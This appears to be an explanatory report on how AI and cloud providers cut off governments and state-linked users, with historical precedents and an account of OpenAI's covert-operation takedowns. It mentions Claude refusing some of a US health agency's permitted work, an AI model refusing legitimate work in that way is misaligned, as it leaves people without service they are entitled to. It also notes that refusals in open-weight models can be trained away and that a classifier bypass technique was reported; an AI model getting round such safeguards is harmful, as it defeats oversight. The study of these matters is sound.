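# When AI providers cut off governments and state-linked customers

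## How a provider can cut off a state

Many governments rent AI from private companies, and some people who work for governments use the same companies' products without saying so. The companies can cut off both. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who was orchestrating a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*. In 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from its president, Brad Smith.

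With a covert account, the company has to work out who is behind it and expect the same person to return under another name or switch to a rival's model. Microsoft knew who its customer was, but had to establish what the ministry was doing with the service and whether that broke the contract. It also had to answer to a paying client. Smith writes that Microsoft reviewed the decision with the ministry. Someone hiding behind an ordinary ChatGPT account is unlikely to get such a discussion.

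A provider is a company that supplies AI models or the cloud computing on which they run. Often two companies are involved. Anthropic develops the Claude models, for example, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to them through their own clouds. In a cut-off, a provider ends or blocks a customer's access to some or all of its services. The provider usually bases this on its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its service, which bind the customer as part of the contract.

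A government customer is a state body that uses a service openly, under a contract, as the Israeli ministry did. A state-linked customer is a company or person that a state owns or controls, or that works for one, and it may have ordinary commercial reasons for buying. A covert operator works for a state but hides this and uses ordinary accounts.

### The means of cut-off

To cut off a customer, a provider must know something about it and control something it depends on. Most of the controls already exist. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys four large vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and finds that all of them can grant or revoke access by organisation or project, confine a service to particular regions, and filter a model's output. Anthropic also documents escalating steps, from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and finally terminating it. How much a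 provider must know about a customer beforehand varies much more than these controls do.

Banning an account takes the most investigation. The provider needs to see what the user typed and what the model wrote back, or at least enough account data to tie several accounts to one operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the evidence in a case involving an influence operation, a deceptive campaign to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and instructed ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One of them generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. OpenAI matched the generated text to posts on five social platforms and concluded that the accounts very likely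 originated in Russia. It named no agency or employer behind them. Prompts can be good evidence of a user's location and aims, but they are much weaker evidence of who pays the user.

A single prompt may reveal very little. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days because its systems can detect state espionage campaigns only by looking across many requests. A ban also ends an account without ending the user's activity, since the user can move to another model or supplier, which is known as substitution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed and links it to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before. Some operators hardly need to move because they already use different models at different stages of their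 work, as OpenAI noted in a later report of the same title (2026).

Disabling one subscription suits a large customer whose identity is undisputed. The provider must know which part of the customer uses which service and for what, and it must sell its services in units small enough to end one without stopping the rest. Microsoft learned enough to do this without opening the ministry's files. According to Smith, its reviewers used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence supported elements of The Guardian's reporting on the storage of intercepted phone calls. Smith also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A provider that promises not to look at its customers' data may have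 to depend on outsiders to learn that a customer has broken its terms. The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

Under a region block, a provider refuses to serve users in listed countries, or companies owned from them, without judging their conduct. The provider has to know where its users are, but location is easy to fake. OpenAI does not serve Russia, yet the users in the 2026 case got in through VPNs, services that disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic noticed that companies from blocked countries were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. It argued that such companies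 face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Ownership is harder to check than location, because the provider has to trace chains of shareholders.

Nationality is even harder to screen for. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the episode.

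A model refusal blocks a request but leaves the customer's access otherwise intact. Developers train the model to decline certain tasks and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during the conversation. Neither method requires the provider to know who is asking, so refusals can stop unidentified users, but they also affect customers the provider would be happy to serve. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When it tightened them for Fable 5, the new classifier blocked one reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent coding work.

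A model's refusals can deprive a state body of part of a service without anyone having decided to do so. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the episode. The judge saw no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

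Declining to renew or update is the slowest method and requires the least knowledge. The provider only has to let a contract run out or withhold the next version. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. A customer that does not get the replacement still has a working system, though it falls further behind competing systems with each release, and the customer has time to look for another supplier. A company can also leave one programme and stay in others. Google quit a Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, and later signed a much broader agreement with the same department.

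### Where the model runs

The number of these means available to a provider depends on whose computers run the model. A hosted model runs on machines that the provider or its cloud partner controls, so one of them can end access remotely. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission. Classified government networks fall in between, and the contracts for them differ widely.

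| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | Account details, prompts and outputs, within its promises on privacy and retention | A request, an account, a region, or everyone |
| A commercial cloud partner | The cloud company can retain and review some traffic; the developer generally sees none | The cloud company can suspend a customer; the developer can withdraw a whole model |
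| A classified network, with no access for the developer (Claude) | Nothing after delivery | Future models and the contract |
| A classified cloud, with safeguards that the developer runs (OpenAI's description) | Enough, OpenAI says, to verify that its limits hold | Uses that its safeguards catch; the contract, after a breach |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Nothing | Nothing that the customer has already downloaded |

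On its own service, a provider sets most of the limits on its access to customer data. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic had agreed to retain nothing for some business customers, but in June 2026 it ended these arrangements for its most capable models, with exceptions for eligible organisations.

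When a provider offers its models through a cloud partner, the partner does much of the monitoring. On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, model developers cannot access the accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to its newest models there, but the reviewers work for Amazon. Under this arrangement, described in AWS's *Data retention*, prompts and outputs stay within AWS for up to 30 days, and Anthropic does not receive them. If automated checks suggest a violation, AWS may email the customer questions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It may suspend the customer from one model or from all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or does not reply.

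Google's procedure is similar, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement, who may well include large public bodies, from ordinary prompt logging, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. The exemption matters less for the strongest models, for which Google logs everything. Google and Anthropic give different accounts of what happens to the logged data. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

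A developer that offers its model through a cloud platform may have to rely on the platform to notice that a ministry is breaking the usage policy. The developer can still withdraw the model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft also stopped, which cut off all of the model's customers on those platforms at once.

Anthropic had less power on the Pentagon's classified networks than either side's rhetoric might suggest. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's role ended once it had provided the model to the department or its main contractor. It could not view prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic might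 never have found out if officials had ignored it. The department first told the court that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that argument and warned instead of a "poisoned" replacement model. Supplying a replacement is the only way the developer can still affect the system, but the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it.

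OpenAI describes a very different arrangement with the same department, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In a statement defending the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates and can update, that security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved, and that it could terminate the contract after a breach. Google reportedly conceded more. According to a report cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. How much power a provider keeps on a classified system depends more on who runs the filters and who may change them than on secrecy alone.

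Military planners have reason to want that control for themselves. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that when an armed force connects directly to a provider's system, the provider decides when to update it, how it handles refusals and what counts as acceptable use. It proposes placing state-owned software between the force and any model so that the force can replace the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and recommends open-weight models, which no vendor can withdraw and a government can run on machines with no outside connection.

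A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model once a state has downloaded it. The model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but Ansari points to research showing that further training can disable them. Ansari rates none of the twenty control mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The state still partly depends on others, however. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call open weights a more capable hedge than many assume, but also a more politically exposed one. A model such as the Chinese Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs a lot of hardware, and a government that rents this hardware can be cut off by the company that supplies it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) adds that downloaded weights leave "important upstream dependencies unresolved".

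### Who makes the decision

A customer can lose access in much the same way for quite different reasons, and it matters who made the decision. In both opening cases, the provider chose the rule, judged the evidence and carried out the sanction, so any complaint about error or unfairness should be directed at the provider. Anthropic also chose its own ownership rule, although it defends the rule partly by appealing to the interests of the United States and its allies.

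The provider may instead be obeying its home government. Anthropic made the June 2026 suspension because the US government had applied export controls, and it restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them. Customers could lose the service without breaking any rule. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and conclude that access to the leading models is now a privilege granted by the state that produces them. A foreign ministry that loses access this way gains little by arguing with the company.

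A state can also push a provider out. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the provider's usage policy says. Anthropic, whose Claude was already running on classified networks, insisted on two exceptions. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. The government uses such findings to exclude suppliers from procurement. The district court ruled in August that these measures were unlawful, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation of the company, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

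Anthropic had not withdrawn its service in this dispute, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two could not agree. The defence secretary had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. When he expelled the company, he announced that it would keep serving the department for up to six months.

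## Cloud, platform and satellite precedents, 2010 to 2022

Technology companies cut off political and military customers long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. These companies supplied web hosting, social media pages and satellite internet rather than AI models, but they faced the same practical questions about evidence, notice and appeal. The earliest of these customers, WikiLeaks, was not a state, but its case is relevant because its provider cut it off a day after hearing from a senator's staff.

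### WikiLeaks and Amazon, 2010

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Within hours attackers were flooding its website with traffic to knock it offline. WikiLeaks moved its data to Amazon's cloud, which was big enough to withstand the attacks, according to *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), a law review article. On 30 November staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, contacted Amazon. They left questions with a press secretary, including whether there were "plans to take the site down", CT Mirror (2010) reported. Amazon called back the next morning to say that WikiLeaks was no longer on its cloud.

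Accounts differ on whether Amazon decided to drop WikiLeaks before or after Lieberman publicly called on companies to do so. *A Free Irresponsible Press* describes Amazon as responding to the call the same day. But the call appeared in a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee press release, *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks*, in which Lieberman says Amazon had already told his staff of its decision. The public call therefore came too late to have caused the decision, although the private questions may well have influenced it. Amazon apparently had no order from the government or a court.

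In a statement a day later, printed in full in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon denied that either a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted the removal. Its terms of service required customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that the content would injure nobody, and Amazon said that WikiLeaks met neither condition. It also said it was not credible that WikiLeaks had carefully redacted the 250,000 documents it was publishing. By 30 November, however, newspapers had counted only 272 published cables. Amazon may have shared a common misunderstanding. *A Free Irresponsible Press* examined 111 stories in major newspapers and found that 68 wrongly reported the release of thousands of cables or of the whole collection. Boing Boing also pointed out that US government documents carry no copyright, which made Amazon's argument about rights look weak.

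WikiLeaks called Amazon cowardly and accused it of lying, according to the AFP news agency report *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). It had already found another host, the French company OVH. Then EveryDNS, the American firm that directed visitors from WikiLeaks' web address to its servers, dropped it too, saying that the attacks threatened other clients. The site disappeared for several hours and came back under a Swiss address. WikiLeaks had more trouble replacing its income after PayPal suspended its account on 4 December and MasterCard, Visa and Bank of America followed within two weeks. A PayPal executive said that the State Department had deemed WikiLeaks' activities illegal, but the department had said in its letter only that someone had supplied the documents to WikiLeaks illegally.

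OVH handled similar pressure differently. France's industry minister wanted WikiLeaks off French servers, and OVH asked judges in Lille and Paris to rule on whether the site was legal. The Lille court rejected the request twice and the Paris court wanted further argument, so OVH kept hosting the site, according to AFP's *French web host need not shut down WikiLeaks site* (2010). Its managing director, Octave Klaba, said neither politicians nor OVH should decide whether to close the site, and that the company would fulfil its contract. The cables later moved to a server run by Sweden's Pirate Party.

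Few of Amazon's critics disputed its right to choose its customers. A commentary published by Common Dreams (2010) noted that the US constitution bars the government, but not a web host, from silencing a publisher, yet still blamed Amazon for giving in to unofficial pressure. *A Free Irresponsible Press* goes further, arguing that Amazon made the judgment an official would have to make before banning publication. An official would probably have lost in court, but no court could review Amazon's decision because Amazon is a private company.

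### Myanmar's military and Facebook, 2018 and 2021

On 27 August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations in Myanmar, including the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, and the military's Myawady television network. Slodkowski reported in *Facebook bans Myanmar army chief, others in unprecedented move* (2018) that Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, and that a spokeswoman said those banned could not appeal. Hours before the ban, United Nations investigators had reported that the army carried out mass killings and gang rapes of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, with "genocidal intent". Facebook said it had relied on the UN findings, media reports and the work of human rights groups.

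The removed pages and accounts had almost 12 million followers. Facebook (2018) gave different grounds for two sets of removals. It took down six pages and six accounts connected to the banned officers and organisations because experts had found evidence that many of those officers and groups had committed or enabled serious abuses, but it cited no rule in their case. It removed another 46 pages and 12 accounts for breaking its misrepresentation policy by promoting the army's messages while posing as independent news and opinion pages.

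Domino (2021), a legal adviser at the International Commission of Jurists, argues in *Beyond the coup in Myanmar* that Facebook based the 2018 ban on neither the UN report nor its published Community Standards. Her claim about the report is too strong, since Facebook's announcement refers to it, but she is right that the officers could not have learned from the announcement which standard they had broken. They do not seem to have had any warning either. A colonel in the military's information unit told Reuters that he did not know Facebook had removed the pages, and Myanmar's government asked Facebook for its reasons afterwards.

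Min Aung Hlaing immediately opened an account on VK, a Russian social network. He attracted about 37,000 followers there, compared with 1.3 million and 2.8 million on his two Facebook accounts, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Russian 'Facebook' bans Myanmar army chief, hardline monk*. VK banned him too within three weeks, after users complained.

The army's covert presence on Facebook proved harder to remove. In October 2018 Facebook took down another 13 pages, with 1.35 million followers, with help from findings shared by The New York Times. In December it removed 425 more, with about 2.5 million followers, many of which had posed as entertainment, beauty or lifestyle pages. In June 2020 Myanmar's military, the Tatmadaw, returned openly with an official page, the Tatmadaw True News Information Team. Domino attributes the return partly to Facebook's decision to ban selected officers and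 outlets rather than the whole institution. The page later spread the army's claims of election fraud, which became its pretext for seizing power on 1 February 2021.

Facebook tightened its restrictions in steps after the coup. On 11 February it reduced the reach of military pages that had kept spreading misinformation, and stopped letting Myanmar's government agencies request content removals through the channel it reserves for authorities. On 24 February it banned the rest of the military and the state and media bodies the military controlled, and barred military-linked businesses from advertising. Facebook (2021) gave much fuller reasons this time, citing the army's record of abuses, its earlier violations on the platform, new violations since the coup, and the greater danger the coup had created. It exempted ministries that provide essential public services, such as health and education.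 It used a 2019 report by the UN investigators to identify the army's businesses, and in December it removed those businesses' own pages.

Domino supports a comprehensive ban but objects to the timing. The first two reasons had been true for years, and the other two applied as much in the first week after the coup as in the fourth. By 24 February the junta had blocked Facebook in Myanmar, although many people still reached it through VPNs.

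Nine months after the coup, eight people with knowledge of the army's tactics told Reuters that the army was using fake accounts to promote the junta. It had assigned thousands of soldiers to what it called "information combat". A captain who had defected said soldiers each had to create several fake accounts and post the talking points they were given. Reuters found about 200 military personnel using personal accounts to spread the army's claims across several platforms. In more than 100 cases, dozens of copycat accounts repeated their posts within minutes. Facebook said its ban and repeated takedowns had made such misuse harder. The army's covert operation existed before 2018, and the ban left the army with few other ways to use the platform.

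The ban's effect on the army's audience is hard to isolate. Human Rights Myanmar compared the Facebook reach of 50 media outlets in January 2021 with their reach during the elections five years later. Views of military-affiliated media fell by 76%, and those of independent media by 23%. The group attributes much of the difference to public distrust of the military, but internet shutdowns, the cost of data and changes to Facebook's algorithms also reduced audiences. State-owned outlets in the sample were still posting, so the figures partly cover media that the ban had not removed. Banned military businesses keep coming back, sometimes under other names, according to Mizzima's *Meta removes against Myanmar military accounts following advocacy report*.

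### NSO Group and Amazon, 2021

In July 2021 it emerged that Amazon had closed cloud accounts and infrastructure linked to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. Pegasus can extract messages and photos from a phone, record calls and switch on the microphone, and governments have reportedly used it to spy on particular people. NSO said its tools served only to save lives by preventing crime and terrorism, according to ITPro's *AWS shuts down NSO Group infrastructure*.

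For its *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), Amnesty International examined the phones of journalists and human rights defenders and traced infections to the servers involved. It found that the early stages of attacks were reaching phones through CloudFront, an Amazon service that delivers web content, and said that using cloud services helped NSO Group avoid some methods of detection. Amazon told CNN that it had "acted quickly" once it learned of the activity (*Amazon Web Services disables cloud accounts linked to NSO Group*). According to The Wire, Amnesty had informed Amazon in May, two months before the account closures became public. Amazon's statement does not specify whether it acted in May or only when the story was about to appear.

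NSO's government clients had no contract with Amazon for this infrastructure and may not have known whose servers their spyware used. Amazon could therefore disrupt a surveillance tool without accusing any particular state of misusing it. Data Center Dynamics reported that other companies were still hosting Pegasus after Amazon stopped, so the disruption may have been limited.

### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

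On 4 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Microsoft suspended all new sales of its products and services in Russia. It said it was working "in lockstep" with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and was stopping many other parts of its Russian business to comply with sanctions, according to Interfax's *Microsoft suspends new sales in Russia* (2022). Apple, Cisco, SAP, AMD, Intel and TSMC had already taken similar steps, ITPro reported in *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*.

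Microsoft's suspension of new sales in Russia worked much like a region block, applying equally to a Russian school and a Russian ministry, regardless of their conduct. It was milder than switching off existing services because it did not by itself disable software that customers were already running. Microsoft presented the decision as both a response to the invasion and a matter of compliance, which makes it hard to separate the company's choice from its legal duty. The company was not neutral in the war, and by 23 March it had committed more than $35 million to humanitarian assistance and relief for Ukraine, over half of it as technology. Russia, meanwhile, was restricting its citizens' access to apps that supported Ukraine.

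The most abrupt cut-off of the war reportedly affected Ukraine, whose forces depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Three people who knew of the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer switch off the service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, in areas including the southern region of Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Surveillance drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav "stalled entirely" and failed (Euromaidan Press, *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*).

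Ukrainian officials and advisers confirmed that service failed near the front, but the claim that Musk ordered the shutdown is less certain because it relies on sources Reuters did not name. The military setback seems to have been temporary, since Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. But a customer in the middle of a battle has no time to find another supplier, so even a short interruption can do damage that it would not do to an office.

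Musk's refusal to provide Starlink for another Ukrainian operation is a separate case that became public earlier. The complaint then was that he had declined to provide coverage, not that he had withdrawn it. Fortune (2023) reported that US senators asked the Defense Department why Musk, and not a government official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network. Senator Jack Reed said that no private citizen could "have the last word" on US national security. Ukraine and, to some extent, American policy towards the war depended on decisions made in a company office in California.

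### Project Nimbus

A government that foresees this risk can try to remove it through negotiation. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract runs for an initial seven years and can be extended, according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, which republished a later investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. The reporters used leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract, and spoke to people familiar with the negotiations.

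The Guardian's investigation describes two unusual demands in Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon. The first prohibits the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. They cannot suspend or withdraw access, including for security services and military units, according to a summary of the findings by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The second requires the companies to secretly alert Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. Israeli officials anticipated legal challenges over the use of the technology in the occupied West Bank and Gaza, the investigation found. The contract also bars the companies from halting services because of boycott pressure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Nimbus*.

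Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, which addresses the allegation about secret alerts more directly than the one about suspension. Google had earlier told The Intercept that Nimbus was for government ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It added, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the work was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment at the time.

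Google's account and the leaked terms are partly compatible. A contract can require a ministry to follow a usage policy and also bar the provider from suspending the ministry for breaching it. The policy would still apply, but Google would lose its main means of enforcing it. The reported terms therefore differ from an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves the provider no limits of its own to enforce. The two are harder to reconcile on who the customers are, because the investigation describes terms that cover military units and security services.

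If the reporting is accurate, Google and Amazon gave up in 2021 the power to cut off service to Israel, which Microsoft used against an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. Israel could still lose access, because a contract does not bind the supplier's own government, which can order a cut-off by law, as the United States did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026.

### Discretion without an agreed procedure

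By 2022 providers had shown that they could act on very broad terms. Amazon's rule that content must not injure anyone would cover much journalism, and Facebook banned an army chief without naming a rule. Large customers could negotiate limits on this discretion, as Israel reportedly did, but WikiLeaks had rented its servers on standard terms and lacked the bargaining power to change them.

Providers usually acted after others drew attention to the customer: Senate staff in 2010, UN investigators in 2018 and Amnesty in 2021. Such scrutiny is uneven. Domino points out that Facebook suspended Donald Trump soon after the attack on the US Capitol, then referred the decision to its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's rulings. Facebook banned Myanmar's generals only after they had incited far worse violence for years, and it offered them no appeal.

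People who thought these decisions needed a better procedure disagreed about who should run it. hroberts (2010), writing on a Harvard University blog, accepted that WikiLeaks had no right to any particular host, but argued that since only a couple of dozen companies could keep a site online under attacks of that size, there should at least be some deliberation before they all refused it. Domino wanted companies to follow international human rights standards and use the least intrusive measure that would work, with permanent suspension as the most extreme. OVH wanted a judge to decide. Reed's objection to Musk implied that the government should have the final say where national security was at stake. For WikiLeaks, that would have left the decision with the government whose cables had leaked.

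## Bans on covert state-linked accounts since 2024

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's security staff already tracked these groups, which helped the companies recognise them among OpenAI's users. The hackers had used the models for tasks including translation, research and fixing code. OpenAI concluded that the models had given them little that they could not have got from other tools.

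The closest precedent is Facebook's removal of the pages that Myanmar's army ran under false names. Facebook could see the published posts and the accounts behind them. An AI provider sees operators earlier, when they draft posts, ask for translations or write up the week's work, but it often cannot see where the text goes next.

OpenAI has reported on such bans regularly since. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including criminal scams with no connection to a state. A year later it said it had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

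### How a takedown works

A takedown removes a group of accounts judged to belong to one operation. It starts with a lead, which may come from another company. Meta, Facebook's owner, supplied the lead for "No Bell", a case of likely Russian origin in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In another case, some AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a fake think tank. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour because a spy and a student may both want a text translated or a website built.

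The investigators next work out which accounts belong together. In one 2025 case, many accounts with Korean-speaking users were active in the same narrow time windows, and each was used for one kind of task. In another, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which are deceptive emails meant to steal passwords or other data.

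They also search the public internet for text that the model wrote. In a case called "Fish Food," one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Someone who saw only the tweets would have had little reason to connect the accounts. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, described a similar discovery in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). A Chinese operation had posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites, and Nimmo said his team could not have linked the two without seeing how the operators used AI.

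Attribution is harder, and OpenAI can often identify only a country, because prompts rarely show who is paying the user. Language and working hours help establish location. One group of users posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and kept mainland office hours.

OpenAI adjusts its wording to the evidence. It said the accounts promoting the fake think tank "very likely originated in Russia", but called a small network of accounts only "potentially affiliated" with a Chinese influence operation. It said the evidence on the Korean-speaking users fitted what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, but that it could not make the attribution independently. Several other operations looked like the work of marketing firms. Such a firm may be working for a government, a private client or both, so a Russian or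 Chinese origin does not by itself show that an account is state-linked.

OpenAI then disables the accounts and may pass identifying details to other companies, which can act against the parts of the operation they host. Meta, for example, banned the Facebook pages in No Bell. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also shared information with the authorities about two operations it exposed in October 2026. OpenAI usually publishes its findings last, giving the operation a nickname and including examples of its posts, which lets journalists and researchers look for more of them.

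### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI usually rates an influence operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far the operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | An OpenAI case at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own community | Chinese-run accounts criticising US tariffs (June 2026) |
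| 2 | Several platforms without real spread, or one platform with spread to several communities | "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK (revised in October 2025) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Accounts feeding the Russian Rybar network (February 2026, top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under invented bylines (October 2026) |
| 5 | Amplification by a prominent person | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America (October 2026) |
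| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | None |

The scale tracks where material travelled, not how many people believed it. It rates an operation by the furthest point its material reached, so a campaign whose posts almost everyone ignored can still rank high if one newspaper or politician picks up one of its stories.

In 2024 OpenAI rated the Stop News operation Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

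### Officials and contractors, October 2025 to August 2026

Some of the accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 had sought help planning or promoting surveillance tools rather than running influence operations. One user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related. Another asked for promotional material for a tool to scan Western social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Neither asked the model to carry out surveillance, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used such tools. OpenAI thought the users were acting as individuals and that no Chinese institution had adopted ChatGPT.

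OpenAI's February 2026 disclosure of a campaign against Japan's prime minister revealed much more about the organisation involved. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was not yet prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI found limited use of one of its hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

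The refusal did not stop the campaign, but because the user still had access to the account, OpenAI learned what happened next. The user's other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and dozens of tactics. The tactics included forging documents and filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real activity online, but none of the content it found seemed to come from its models.

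The same OpenAI report covers the Fish Food accounts, which are linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Their users generated material for Rybar's own channels and for channels that declared no connection to it. One user also asked ChatGPT to edit or translate proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

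The seven tweets from one prompt are close to a natural experiment on whether AI made the posts popular. One posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers received over 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers received 57. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the AI text. Nimmo had already argued in 2024 that distribution was the main obstacle for such operations and that AI did nothing to remove it (Michigan Public, 2024).

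No Bell got around this problem by placing its articles with established publications. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI counted 53 articles with this byline and found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation did poorly on social media, where one of its Facebook pages had some 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. The articles were enough for a rating at the low end of Category 4.

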